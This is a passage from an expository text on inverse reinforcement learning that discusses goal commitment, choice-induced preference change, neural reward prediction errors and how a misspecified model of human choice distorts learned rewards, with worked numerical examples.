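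The fourth reading is that adopting a goal creates reward, as the second view holds. A child may work hard on a tower of blocks and knock it down as soon as it's finished. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people take up a sport for company or exercise, but once play begins they want to win. Holton and colleagues suggest that concrete goals like these keep people moving towards values such as health, which are too abstract to guide each step. Chu and Schulz go further with an idea they call speculative, that a goal is worth something as soon as a person adopts it because it guides what she thinks about and does next.

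An observer who saw only the persistence could not tell which of these readings was right. Suppose someone loses 0.1 for every minute she waits for dinner and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 2. In the morning she decides to make lasagne. In the evening she finds that a takeaway would be ready ten minutes sooner, and the shorter wait alone makes the takeaway better by 1. She still makes the lasagne on 88% of such evenings. That rate implies βΔQ ≈ 2, so she acts as if the lasagne were better by 1. Something has therefore added 2 to the lasagne's value, equivalent to 20 minutes of waiting, and what IRL infers depends on where that 2 enters the human model.

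| Human model | Where the 2 comes from | Inferred reward for lasagne over takeaway | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | An error in choosing | −1 | Ordering the takeaway |
| Saving effort | The cost of thinking again | −1, plus a cost of 2 for reconsidering | Doing the comparison for her |
| Protection from temptation | Health and expense, which she weighed in the morning | +1, whatever she had planned | Keeping the menu out of sight |
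| Reward created by the goal | Having chosen the lasagne | +1 while it is her goal, −1 otherwise | Helping her finish cooking |

A method that gave each dinner a single fixed reward would find +1. It would then recommend lasagne on evenings when she had planned nothing, which would be right only if the third reading were true.

### An offer to switch automatically

Holton and colleagues suggest conditions under which each useful function of commitment should make it stronger. If commitment saves effort, people should commit more when there are many alternatives or when information about them is hard to get. If it guards against temptation, they should commit more when they expect to be tempted. If it supplies motivation, they should commit more strongly to goals that serve abstract values, like climbing a mountain, than to goals like getting something to eat. No one has yet compared all three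 explanations with plain bias in one experiment.

The suits game could be adapted to test whether commitment saves effort or defends against temptation. A coin toss would decide each player's starting suit, so that existing tastes could not explain why players keep to it, and players would still keep their tokens when they switched. Some players would see on screen how many rounds each suit should take to finish. If commitment saves effort, they should persist less, because they would no longer have to work this out themselves. Others would learn at the start that small instant prizes will sometimes appear on cards outside their suit. If commitment is a defence, they should hold to their suits more firmly, even in rounds with no prize on offer.

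That leaves bias and reward created by the goal, which both predict that people will persist even when they can see the numbers. To tell these two apart, the computer could offer to switch suits for the player whenever another would finish sooner, and show how much money this would save her on average. It would make the offer once before the coin toss and again when her suit is half complete. Someone who regards her persistence as a mistake should accept both times. Someone for whom the goal has created reward should accept before she has a suit and refuse once she has one. Since she might also refuse out of inertia, automatic switching should be the default, so that she has to act to turn it down. The experimenter could then raise the price of refusing until she gives in, which would measure how much money finishing that suit had come to be worth to her.

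## Does choosing an option change how much a person likes it?

Someone who commits to a goal may come to think less of the alternatives. Psychologists have tested a simpler version of this idea since 1956 by asking people to choose between two things they seem to like equally, then measuring how much they like each one. If choosing does change how much people like things, every choice an observer records may alter the reward the observer is trying to infer.

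### Brehm's experiment

The psychologist Jack Brehm reported the first such experiment in *Postdecision Changes in Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). People rated the desirability of eight household articles worth about $15 to $30 each, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio. They then chose between two that they had rated about the same, and rated the articles again. Ratings of the chosen article tended to rise, and ratings of the rejected one tended to fall. Psychologists call this widening gap "spreading", and many later experiments found it too.

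Two theories explain why choosing might have this effect. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, someone who has just turned down a good radio feels uncomfortable about giving it up, and eases the discomfort by deciding that the radio wasn't so good. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people are often unsure what they like and infer it from what they have done. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) describes a shopper who remembers buying a brand of shampoo, assumes that she had a good reason and concludes that she likes it. She may have forgotten that she was in a rush that day. In effect, she runs inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on herself with a poor human model, which doesn't account for choices made in a rush.

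### How spreading can appear when nothing has changed

For half a century, psychologists took spreading as evidence that choosing changes preferences. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) objected that spreading can appear even if preferences stay the same.

Suppose a toaster is truly worth 6 to someone and a lamp is worth 5. Her ratings are slightly noisy, and at first she gives both 5.5. The experimenter concludes that she likes them equally and asks her to choose. She takes the toaster, because she has preferred it all along. When she rates them again, her ratings happen to be accurate, so she gives the toaster 6 and the lamp 5.

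| | Toaster | Lamp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value throughout | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| First rating | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Choice | Taken | Rejected | – |
| Second rating | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The ratings have spread by 1, although her preferences have not changed.

The spreading appears because the experimenter sorts the items by her choice, which carries information that the first ratings missed. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, she takes the toaster 88% of the time, and the average spread is 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 1 = 0.76. If she picked at random, the average spread would be zero, because noise would be as likely to lower the chosen item's rating relative to the other as to raise it.

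Chen and Risen's argument assumes that ratings partly reflect preferences, that choices do too, and that ratings are imperfect. They also offered a theorem that spreading must appear on average under these assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, though it holds in a particular case. One weak step in the proof is the claim that items first rated some distance apart will, on average, stay that far apart. The step is weak because an item that scored highly partly by luck tends to get a lower rating the next time. The example of the toaster and the lamp does not need this step, because the two items start with equal ratings.

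In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings. The ratings of the chosen and rejected items spread apart after choices between equally rated items, but hardly spread after choices between a liked item and a disliked one. Dissonance theory predicts the same difference, because an easy choice leaves little to regret. Experimenters who found this difference in real people therefore could not tell whether changed preferences or noisy ratings had caused it.

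Experiments that measured choices instead of ratings had a similar problem. Egan, Santos and Bloom tested four-year-olds with three stickers, A, B and C, that each child seemed to like equally. A child who had taken A over B then chose between B and C. Children took B 37% of the time, compared with 53% when the experimenter had given them A. Rejecting B seemed to have made it less attractive, but fixed preferences would produce a similar result. Of the six ways to rank three stickers, three put A above B: ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of those three, so children who always followed fixed preferences would take B about a third of the time.

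### Why the error matters for inferring rewards

An observer who treats every rating as exact must conclude that the toaster's value rose from 5.5 to 6 and the lamp's fell from 5.5 to 5. An observer who allows for noise can explain both ratings and the choice with one fixed reward. Whether the observer infers a change in value from this record therefore depends on the error model. Researchers run the same risk of mistaking noise for a change in value whenever they infer such a change from behaviour, as in the experiments on context and commitment.

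Engineers could easily repeat the psychologists' mistake. A film service might predict that a viewer will like two films equally, but she picks one and later watches more films like it. Her choice may have changed her taste, or the original predictions may have been inaccurate. An IRL method that starts with an uncertain estimate of her tastes would allow for the second possibility, because it would raise its estimate of how much she likes the chosen film as soon as she picked it. An observer who assumes too much noise will make the opposite error and dismiss a real change in taste as random variation.

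*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) criticises alignment research for treating preferences as fixed. Its evidence that preferences change includes the effects of choosing, and that part of its case depends on experiments that avoid Chen and Risen's objection.

### Experiments that avoid the objection

Chen and Risen solved this problem by adding a control group that chose only after rating everything twice. This group's choices reveal just as much about their preferences, but cannot have caused any change between the two ratings. If the ratings of chosen and rejected options spread further apart among people who choose between the two ratings than in the control group, that is evidence that choosing has an effect.

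In their first study, 80 students ranked 15 art prints, and the critical choice was between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th. Among students who chose before ranking the prints a second time, the chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places on the rejected one. Among students who chose after the second ranking, the print they later chose had gained an average of 1.75 places. The difference could easily be due to chance. But the students made a dozen choices and expected to receive only one of the posters they picked, so they may have had little reason to justify any single choice.

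In the second study, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The corresponding figures were 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). About half of the apparent effect therefore appeared in students who had not yet chosen.

In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) made sure that preferences could not guide the choice. Their 21 participants rated how happy they would be to spend a holiday at each of 80 destinations. The researchers then told them that pairs of destination names would flash on the screen too briefly to read, and asked them to pick the left or right one. The screen actually flashed nonsense characters. After each pick, two destinations appeared, with a star above the one the person had supposedly chosen.

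People rated their chosen destinations higher than before, but their ratings of the rejected ones did not fall. In two further groups, with 19 and 20 people, a computer made the choice and neither set of ratings changed. This is evidence that people came to like what they had picked more, but not that they came to dislike what they had rejected.

However, the evidence from blind choices is fairly weak. In Sharot and colleagues' experiment, ratings of chosen and rejected destinations did not change by significantly different amounts at the usual 5% level. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* (2017) describes a similar test in which 44 people chose blindly between landscapes, and their ratings did not change. The cover story also gave Sharot's participants a reason to think that their picks revealed an unconscious preference. They may have updated their beliefs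 about their own tastes, as Bem's theory predicts, without any change in how much they would enjoy the holiday.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic ran a much larger test, with real payments and no deception. One of their target gambles gave a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some people first chose between a target like this and an obviously worse gamble, such as one with only a 27% chance of £4.70. Others chose between the target and an obviously better gamble, such as one with a 37% chance. The researchers assigned these pairs at random, so chance determined who chose the target and who rejected it. Everyone then chose between the target and a new gamble that was neither obviously better nor obviously worse.

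Over eight such choices, the 298 people who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times on average. The 288 who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times, and a group who had never seen them picked them 6.06 times. Merely choosing a gamble therefore had almost no effect on later choices between gambles with known odds. The result is weaker evidence about dissonance, because nobody has much to regret after turning down an obviously worse gamble. It may also be easier to change someone's mind about a holiday than about a sum of money. Kanwal and Tran conclude from earlier research that choosing changes preferences most often when those preferences are weak or uncertain to begin with.

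### The average effect

Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that controlled for the artefact. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 that an earlier review found in studies using the traditional method. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) later combined 43 controlled studies with 2,191 people. It found an average effect of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that publication bias explained it.

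The average effect of 0.40 is in standard deviations, which measure how much spreading varies from person to person, so it does not mean that an item gains 0.40 points. In Chen and Risen's second study, which used art prints, spreading differed between the two groups by one place, or 0.38 standard deviations. The average effect is therefore roughly enough to move two prints one place further apart in a ranking of 15.

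Based on these averages, choosing probably affects how people rate things, but they don't show whether it changes what people enjoy or only what they believe they enjoy.

### When people fail to get what they wanted

The fox gave up the grapes because he couldn't reach them, not by choice. *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, a 2020 paper by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, reports six experiments with 1,304 people that tested this situation more directly. In most of them, people took a practice version of a cognitive test and received false feedback. According to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, the researchers told half of them that they had scored in the bottom 20% and the other half that they were in the top 20%. Everyone then predicted how they would feel if they scored in the top 10% on the real test.

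People who believed they had failed predicted that a top score would make them less happy than the other group predicted. But when the researchers later gave everyone a top score, both groups were equally happy, so failure seems to have lowered only people's predictions. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them. Until they received the top score, people who had received poor feedback also said their performance had little to do with who they were or how their lives would go. Sjåstad and colleagues think they were protecting their self-image.

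Equal happiness doesn't completely rule out a change in value. The top score was a bigger surprise to people who thought they had failed, and their pleasure at the surprise may have made up for caring less about the test.

People also adjust their views of events they do not control. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) found that people judged a future political outcome more desirable when it seemed more likely, but only if they were personally invested in the result. They were not responsible for the outcome, so they had no failure of their own to explain away.

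An IRL system could easily mistake discouragement for a change in what someone wants. Suppose passing an exam is worth 8 to a student who thinks she has a 50% chance, so entering is worth 4. After a bad practice result, she lowers her estimate to 25%, and entering is worth only 2. A system that assumed she still put her chance at 50% would infer that passing was now worth 4 to her. If she also underestimated how good passing would feel, the inferred value would be lower still. A system that acted on this estimate might stop helping her prepare for an exam she would be very happy to pass.

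### Watching someone for months

The effect of a choice would have to last or build up to matter over months. There is little evidence on how long it lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one older study in which spreading was constant for 30 minutes and another in which it had disappeared after 90 minutes. Both results are doubtful, because the traditional method does not separate the effect of choosing from the artefact.

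In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) found that after two and a half to three years, people still rated the destinations they had chosen in difficult decisions higher than they had at first. In a control group, a computer made the first choices, and people chose for themselves only at the end of the study. But just nine people in each group completed the follow-up. Izuma and Murayama also point out that choices made years apart may contain different amounts of noise, and that the 2012 paper does not report a significant difference between the groups at the follow-up.

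Even a small effect could become important if it lasted and repeated choices added to it. Suppose someone at first likes two cafés equally, chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and values a café 0.1 more each time she picks it. After one visit, she has a 52.5% chance of picking the same café again. If the increases never fade, then once she has made 20 more visits to one café than the other, the difference in value is 2 and she has an 88% chance of picking the one she has visited more. But if half of the difference fades between visits, it can never exceed 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, and her chance of picking either café never exceeds 55%.

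Sharot and colleagues' experiments cannot show which of these cases is more realistic, because each destination appeared in only one pair. In everyday life, people also learn from what they choose. Someone who visits a café finds out whether she likes the coffee, and this could easily outweigh a boost of 0.1. Habit would make her choices even harder to interpret, since Wagner and colleagues' repetition bias would make her return to the same café even if she liked it no more than before.

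The effect of a single choice is probably too small and uncertain for an IRL system to need a special correction. If repeated choices do build up a lasting preference, a system that regularly updated its estimates could track the change. A system that fitted one fixed reward to the whole record would infer that she had preferred that café from the start, even though she might just as easily have come to prefer the other.

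## What can brain measurements add to choices?

Someone who keeps returning to one café may have come to like it more, or she may have fallen into a habit. Her visits look the same in both cases, but her brain might respond differently to the coffee. If neuroscientists could measure how rewarding each outcome was, an observer could compare the measurements with her choices and work out which were mistakes. The best-studied candidate for such a measure is a brain signal that seems to track the difference between the reward people get and the reward they expected.

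### Learning from surprise

The reward prediction error, which Gershman used to score goals, is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The learner then adds αδ to its estimate V(s), where α is again the learning rate.

*Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* (Caplin and Dean, 2008) describes a 1994 experiment that recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in a thirsty monkey. A tone sounded shortly before the monkey received fruit juice. Suppose the juice is worth 1, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the monkey expects nothing at first. The first juice produces an error of 1 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of hearing the tone to 0.5. The second produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, raising that value to 0.75. After many trials the value reaches 1, and the juice produces no error. The tone now produces an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, because the monkey can't predict when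 it will sound. If no juice follows, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

The neurons followed this pattern. At first they fired in response to the juice but not the tone, and after training they fired in response to the tone instead. When the juice failed to arrive, their activity dropped below its usual level. These results led many neuroscientists to abandon the idea that dopamine signalled reward itself.

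If we treated the firing as a measure of reward, we would conclude that the trained monkey enjoys tones and doesn't care about juice. Even a perfect record of δ would not be enough to identify the reward, because potential shaping, one of the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate found in choices, doesn't change δ either. Recordings from before training are more useful, because the error equals the reward when a monkey expects nothing before or after the juice.

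### Three rules that any prediction error must obey

Dean's *Neuroeconomics Lecture 1* describes how researchers usually look for prediction errors in people. In a 2003 experiment, thirsty participants in a functional MRI scanner saw symbols that signalled either a tasty juice or a neutral one. The scanner tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for brain activity. The researchers assumed values for the juices and a learning rule, then calculated the prediction error, δ, for each trial. They found that activity in the ventral striatum correlated with δ.

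Caplin and Dean argue that such a test can fail just because the assumed learning rule is wrong. They also simulated the design of one published experiment and found that the prediction errors were almost indistinguishable from the rewards, so a brain region that tracked only reward would have passed the test too.

They asked instead what all prediction error signals must have in common, whatever the rewards and expectations are. Suppose someone holds a lottery ticket and then learns whether she has won or lost $5. Her brain's response can depend on the result and the odds, and it must satisfy three axioms to be a prediction error signal.

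- If winning produces more activity than losing in one lottery, it must do so in every lottery where both are possible. The odds don't change which prize is better.
- If winning produces more activity in lottery p than in lottery q, then losing must too. Expectations must be lower in p, which makes either result a better surprise.
- Results that were certain in advance must all produce the same activity, because none of them is a surprise.

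When there are only two prizes, the converse of Caplin and Dean's theorem also holds. If a signal satisfies all three axioms, we can assign rewards to the prizes and expectations to the lotteries so that the signal rises with reward, falls with expectation and is constant when there is no surprise. With more than two prizes, this requires further axioms.

The table shows three possible signals. The first is the prize in dollars minus its expected value, the second is the prize alone, and the third is surprise, measured as 1 minus the probability of the result.

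| Result | Prediction error | Reward alone | Surprise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, with a 25% chance of winning | 7.5 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Lose, with a 25% chance of winning | −2.5 | −5 | 0.25 |
| Win, with a 75% chance of winning | 2.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Lose, with a 75% chance of winning | −7.5 | −5 | 0.75 |
| Certain win | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Certain loss | 0 | −5 | 0 |

A signal that tracks only reward breaks the third axiom, because it differs between a certain win and a certain loss. A signal that tracks only surprise obeys the third axiom but breaks the other two. For example, it is stronger for a win than for a loss when the chance of winning is 25%, but stronger for a loss when the chance of winning is 75%.

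### Which brain regions passed

Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*, applied the axioms to human brain scans. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms. Activity in the anterior insula, a region folded beneath the brain's outer surface, did not, so no prediction error model can account for that activity. Further analysis suggested that the insula might respond to salience, or how much an outcome stands out.

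This is an unusually direct test of a mathematical assumption about people. Researchers who find evidence against one error model can try another, but the axioms allow for every possible reward, expectation and learning rule, so someone who still thinks the insula encodes prediction errors can adjust very little. Caplin and Dean do assume that rewards and expectations stay consistent over time.

*Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience* (Dean, 2010) illustrates the advantage of axiomatic models over correlation with the example of someone who prefers low-calorie snacks on weekdays and high-calorie ones at weekends. In a regression, calories could significantly predict her choices, even though no fixed ranking of the snacks explains them.

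Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A region passes the third axiom if its responses to a guaranteed win and a guaranteed loss show no detectable difference, which is more likely when the data are noisy. *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) describes a similar test with 14 people. The researchers excluded two for moving too much and analysed the other 12 as if all the data came from one person. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, satisfied the axioms, but it may have combined two signals that differed in timing and size.

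Scanners also don't measure dopamine directly, but *Neuroeconomics* (2014), a commentary in Current Biology, reports that dopamine itself met the conditions in a later study. In *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (2012), Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues used the axioms to look for prediction errors in the brain's magnetic fields, which show the timing of activity more precisely than blood oxygen does. Other researchers have used the axioms to study pain.

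A brain region that passes the test behaves as if it compared some kind of reward and expectation. Dean leaves open whether these are rewards and beliefs in the ordinary sense. The test also can't show whether rewards stay fixed when goals change, but researchers could adapt it to do so. Suppose the prizes were blue and yellow tokens worth the same amount of money, and each person's assigned goal switched from blue to yellow halfway through. If goals create reward, blue tokens should produce the stronger response in the first half and yellow tokens in the second. The first axiom would then hold within each half but fail for the session as a whole.

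### The dispute over dopamine

Neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine does. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting something from liking it, and argue that dopamine is involved in wanting. If they are right, a strong dopamine response to a drug could show that someone will seek it without showing that she will enjoy it. Others think that dopamine guides attention. It is also unclear why the firing of dopamine cells can track prediction errors while the release of dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward, as if it tracked the expected reward.

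In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported another kind of error signal in mice. Dopamine in one part of the striatum tracked how unexpected the animal's own action was, regardless of the reward. They propose that this signal strengthens actions the animal often repeats. It could plausibly be the source of the repetition bias in Wagner and colleagues' model. If so, an observer who treated all dopamine as evidence of reward would mistake habit for preference, even though brain data were supposed to distinguish the two.

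A second dispute is about how animals learn. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2022 that dopamine helps an animal work backwards from a reward to its cause. Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 that prediction errors can explain the dopamine responses at issue, provided the model correctly describes the states the animal distinguishes. In 2026 Dennis Burke and colleagues reported that mice learned more from each reward when the rewards were further apart in time, which the formula with a fixed α does not predict. Even if dopamine signals prediction errors, an observer needs the right states and the right learning rule to infer the reward from them.

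### Predicting choices without watching any

Other brain signals seem to track value itself. Dean describes an experiment in which researchers used monkeys' choices between different amounts of two drinks to work out how much each drink was worth to them. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, tracked the value of the chosen drink on a single scale for both drinks, and value explained their activity better than the amount of liquid did. According to *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making* (2015), many neuroeconomists believe that the brain literally represents subjective value as the rate at which neurons fire.

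Brain data could in principle separate reward from error if they provided an independent measurement of the gap in value between two options. An observer could then work out β, which choices alone cannot reveal.

In 2014 Alec Smith, Douglas Bernheim, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel tested whether brain activity recorded when people weren't making choices could predict their later choices. People looked at pictures of snacks while in a brain scanner, and afterwards chose between snacks. The researchers fitted a model of how the scans related to the choices, then used it to predict choices they had left out of the fitting. The predictions were better than chance but often wrong. Dean likewise says that brain activity can only weakly predict choices between consumer goods, partly because of measurement error.

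The main problem is calibration, which greater accuracy would not solve. A scanner measures brain activity, so researchers have to learn how that activity relates to value, usually from people's choices. The person described earlier prefers a symbol that earns 1 point to one that earns 2, because the first was the better one in its pair. If researchers calibrate a model on her choices, the most accurate version will assign a higher value to the symbol that earns 1. It will predict her next choice perfectly, but researchers won't be able to tell from it whether that choice is a mistake.

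Researchers could instead calibrate the model on cases where the reward is uncontroversial, such as larger and smaller sums of money, and then apply it to the disputed ones. This assumes that the relationship between activity and value carries over, just as paying people a known reward assumes that the planner carries over. *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty* describes a study designed to compare preferences and beliefs inferred from the ventral striatum with those inferred from choices between lotteries. Agreement would support both sets of inferences, but if they disagree, the researchers will have to decide which to believe. The Armstrong-Mindermann theorem does not rule out this kind of progress, because it concerns only behaviour.

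Some economists see no need for brain data. Dean summarises an argument by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that if two theories of the process behind a choice predict different choices, economists can tell them apart from choices alone, and otherwise they don't need to. A machine that is meant to help people does need to tell such theories apart, though, even when they predict the same choices. The four explanations for making lasagne predicted the same dinners but called for different kinds of help.

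Brain data might also show whether people in the experiments on context preferred M₁ to M₂, which gave the same points, because they had enjoyed M₁'s points more or because they misremembered them. Researchers could compare the brain's responses to the two options' points as they arrived. If the responses were the same and people still preferred M₁, distorted memory would be the more likely explanation. The comparison would have to use early trials, because once people expect more from M₁, the same 50 points produce a smaller prediction error.

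### What an active region can tell us

Researchers often infer what a person was thinking or feeling from activity in a brain region, which is called reverse inference. In an experiment that Dean describes, people received offers to split $10. Unfair offers from a human partner produced more activity in the anterior insula than fair ones did, and people were more likely to reject an unfair offer when that activity was stronger. Other studies had linked the insula to disgust and anger, so one reverse inference would be that disgust caused the rejections.

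How strongly the activity supports that conclusion depends on what else activates the region. Suppose the insula is active in 80% of cases of disgust and 40% of other cases, and before the scan we put the chance of disgust at 20%. Seeing activity raises the chance to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.32), or 33%, so disgust is still less likely than not. Rutledge and colleagues also suggest that the insula tracks salience, which is a further reason for caution. In a review of 206 brain-imaging studies, activity there rose with value in some studies and fell in others, as it might if the region responded to anything very good or very bad.

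Activity in the striatum does not always mean a prediction error either. In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Paradoxical Performance for Monetary Incentives*, people trained on a motor task and then performed it for money. The researchers assumed that people expected to succeed on 80% of easy trials and 60% of hard ones, or 70% on average. An offer of $100 would then produce a prediction error of 70. Learning that the trial was easy would produce an error of 80 − 70 = 10, and learning that it was hard would produce an error of −10. Errors simulated this way did not match the striatum's responses, which included a drop in activity during the task.

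The location of brain activity is also weak evidence about how people discount the future. Dean reports Bernheim's point that a machine could handle immediate and delayed rewards in separate parts and still discount exponentially, or handle them together and discount hyperbolically. So even if different brain regions respond to the two kinds of reward, as some evidence suggests, that doesn't show that people discount hyperbolically. Damage to a region can provide stronger evidence than activity in it, as with Holton's patients.

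### People who infer rewards from other people's choices

*Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) also used brain imaging, to study how people solve a version of the inverse problem. The 43 participants first learned the food preferences of two other players, one with tastes similar to their own and one with very different tastes. They then watched each player choose between slot machines that dispensed three foods with different probabilities, but never saw which food came out. On a third of the trials, they chose a machine themselves, knowing they might have to eat what it dispensed.

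If someone who loves crisps and hates raisins keeps choosing the red machine over others, it probably dispenses crisps, so a person with the opposite tastes should avoid it. Collette and colleagues compared this kind of inference with simpler strategies, including one that copied a player with similar tastes and did the reverse of a player with dissimilar tastes. The inference model fitted almost everyone's choices better. Its predictions differed most from those of the copy-or-reverse strategy for the middle-ranked machine, because reversing a ranking leaves the middle item in place.

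Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region often active when people think about other minds, tracked how much the player valued the observed choice, even when the participant disliked the same foods. The signal was stronger in people who learned more successfully from the dissimilar player (a correlation of 0.39). Referees had questioned an earlier analysis that searched small, preselected areas of the brain, and Collette and colleagues replied that the main results also held after correcting for a search of the whole brain.

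Participants already knew what the players liked and had to infer what the machines dispensed, whereas an IRL system usually knows the situation and has to infer the preferences. The players were computer programs with fixed preferences that chose by the Boltzmann rule, although participants believed they were real. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about others as if they had stable preferences, but not that people have a fixed reward function.

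### Inborn rewards and what people value

If neuroscientists settled all these disputes and could read r exactly, they would know which events train the brain. The response to some of these events, such as pain or eating when hungry, is inborn, and circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem play a large part in it. But a person may value things that those circuits don't respond to.

Suppose a child's parents praise her whenever she tells the truth, and prediction errors gradually attach value to honesty. As an adult, she tells the truth even when nobody will ever know. If praise were the only reward involved and the learning rate α were 0.1, each unpraised truth would remove a tenth of the remaining value, leaving about 12% after 20 of them. If she stays honest for years, she may have another source of reward, such as pride, or her honesty may no longer depend on this kind of learning. A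 machine that tried to maximise the original reward signal would arrange for people to praise her whether or not she was honest.

In 2021, Patrick Butlin considered whether AI systems should aim to promote what human reward functions reward. He saw some reason to think this would help people lead good lives, but found considerable uncertainty, partly because psychologists have not settled how reward relates to desires and preferences. On de Font-Reaulx's view, reward signals are fallible evidence of what someone values.

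A brain scan of a smoker who wants to quit might show a strong response to cigarettes, but we already knew she felt drawn to them. If she asks an AI system to keep cigarettes away from her, it still has to decide whether her request or her brain's response better reflects what she values.

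## How far does a wrong model of people distort the learned reward?

A false assumption about people matters only if it changes the reward that a machine learns or how the machine acts on that reward. Some false assumptions do almost no harm, but others can leave the machine with a worse estimate of the reward than if it had never observed anyone.

### A harmless mistake

Someone picks A over B 88% of the time, so β times the gap in value is about 2. If her true β is 2, the gap is 1, but a machine that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 2. It also doubles the gap between every other pair of options, so the ranking stays the same. It still chooses correctly between gambles, because doubling every value doubles every average. The error would matter only if the machine had to compare her reward with something on another scale, such as another person's reward or the inconvenience of interrupting her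 with a question.

This holds only if her β is the same for every choice. Suppose she also chooses between C and D, which differ by 1.5, but pays less attention, so her β for that choice is 1 and she picks C 82% of the time. The machine still assumes β = 1, so it correctly infers a gap of 1.5 between C and D but wrongly infers a gap of 2 between A and B. It still correctly ranks A and C together as the best outcome for her. But if she can't have both, it will give her A and D, when she would rather have B and C.

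### A harmful one

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates a person crossing a small icy grid that contains holes and two rewards. The person looks only a few steps ahead, so she walks to the nearer reward without considering the farther one. A Boltzmann-rational walker would take that path only if the nearer reward was worth almost as much as the farther one. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality will therefore underestimate the farther reward.

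In a simplified version with β = 2, the nearer reward is worth 1 and the distant one is worth 4, but the machine initially assigns equal probability to the distant one being worth 0 or 4. A Boltzmann-rational person would walk to the nearer reward 88% of the time if the distant one were worth 0, but only 0.25% of the time if it were worth 4. After the person walks to the nearer reward once, the machine puts the chance of 4 at 0.3%. But the person couldn't see the distant reward, so the walk carried no information about its value, and a machine that ignored the walk would have stayed at 50%.

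Chan and colleagues scored each inference by the probability it gave to the true reward. In small random environments and a simulated driving task, a machine that assumed Boltzmann rationality could do worse than one that made no inference. Knowing the type of bias often helped a lot, even when the machine assumed the wrong strength for it. For example, a machine that mistook a short horizon for steep discounting still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

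Shah and colleagues found that ignoring a bias often did little harm, but they measured harm by how much reward a planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function. A planner can do well on this measure even when the inferred value of a square is quite wrong, because it may still go to the right square.

### What it means to tolerate an error

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes are harmless when data are unlimited. Write f for the human model that the machine assumes and g for the one that the person really follows. If her true reward function is R\*, the machine sees the policy g(R\*) and learns a reward function Rₕ for which

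f(Rₕ) = g(R\*).

The model f tolerates g if every Rₕ that fits is equivalent to R\*, whatever R\* is. (The full definition also requires that f gives an equivalent reward when it is the correct model, and that g never produces a policy that f rules out.)

Skalse and Abate used two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires Rₕ and R\* to have the same best policies, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. In the example with A, B, C and D, the machine met the weaker standard but failed the stricter one.

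| Assumed model | Tolerated if only the best policies must match | Tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Nothing | Nothing |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any behaviour in which the best actions are always the most likely and no action has zero probability | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some errors, with no simple description | A wrong α |

The optimality model has no tolerance for error because it assumes that a person takes all of the best actions and no others. If she takes a worse action, or never takes one of the best, the machine gets the set of best actions wrong.

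Under Boltzmann rationality, the machine takes a person's most frequent action to be the best one. Random answers 10% of the time therefore do little harm, because people's most frequent answer is still the one they prefer. But the short-sighted walker usually goes the wrong way, so the machine infers the wrong preference. The same happens with people who usually choose a symbol that pays 1 point over one that pays 2, and with a commuter whose habit puts her on the slower train most evenings.

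Even among the standard models, assuming one when a person follows another can distort the learned reward. Suppose a commuter's choices follow maximum causal entropy with α = 1. A second, equally good train home makes a station worth 0.69 more to her. If going there adds five minutes to her journey, which lowers her reward by 0.5, she will still choose that station on 55% of evenings. A machine that assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer that the slower route had the higher reward.

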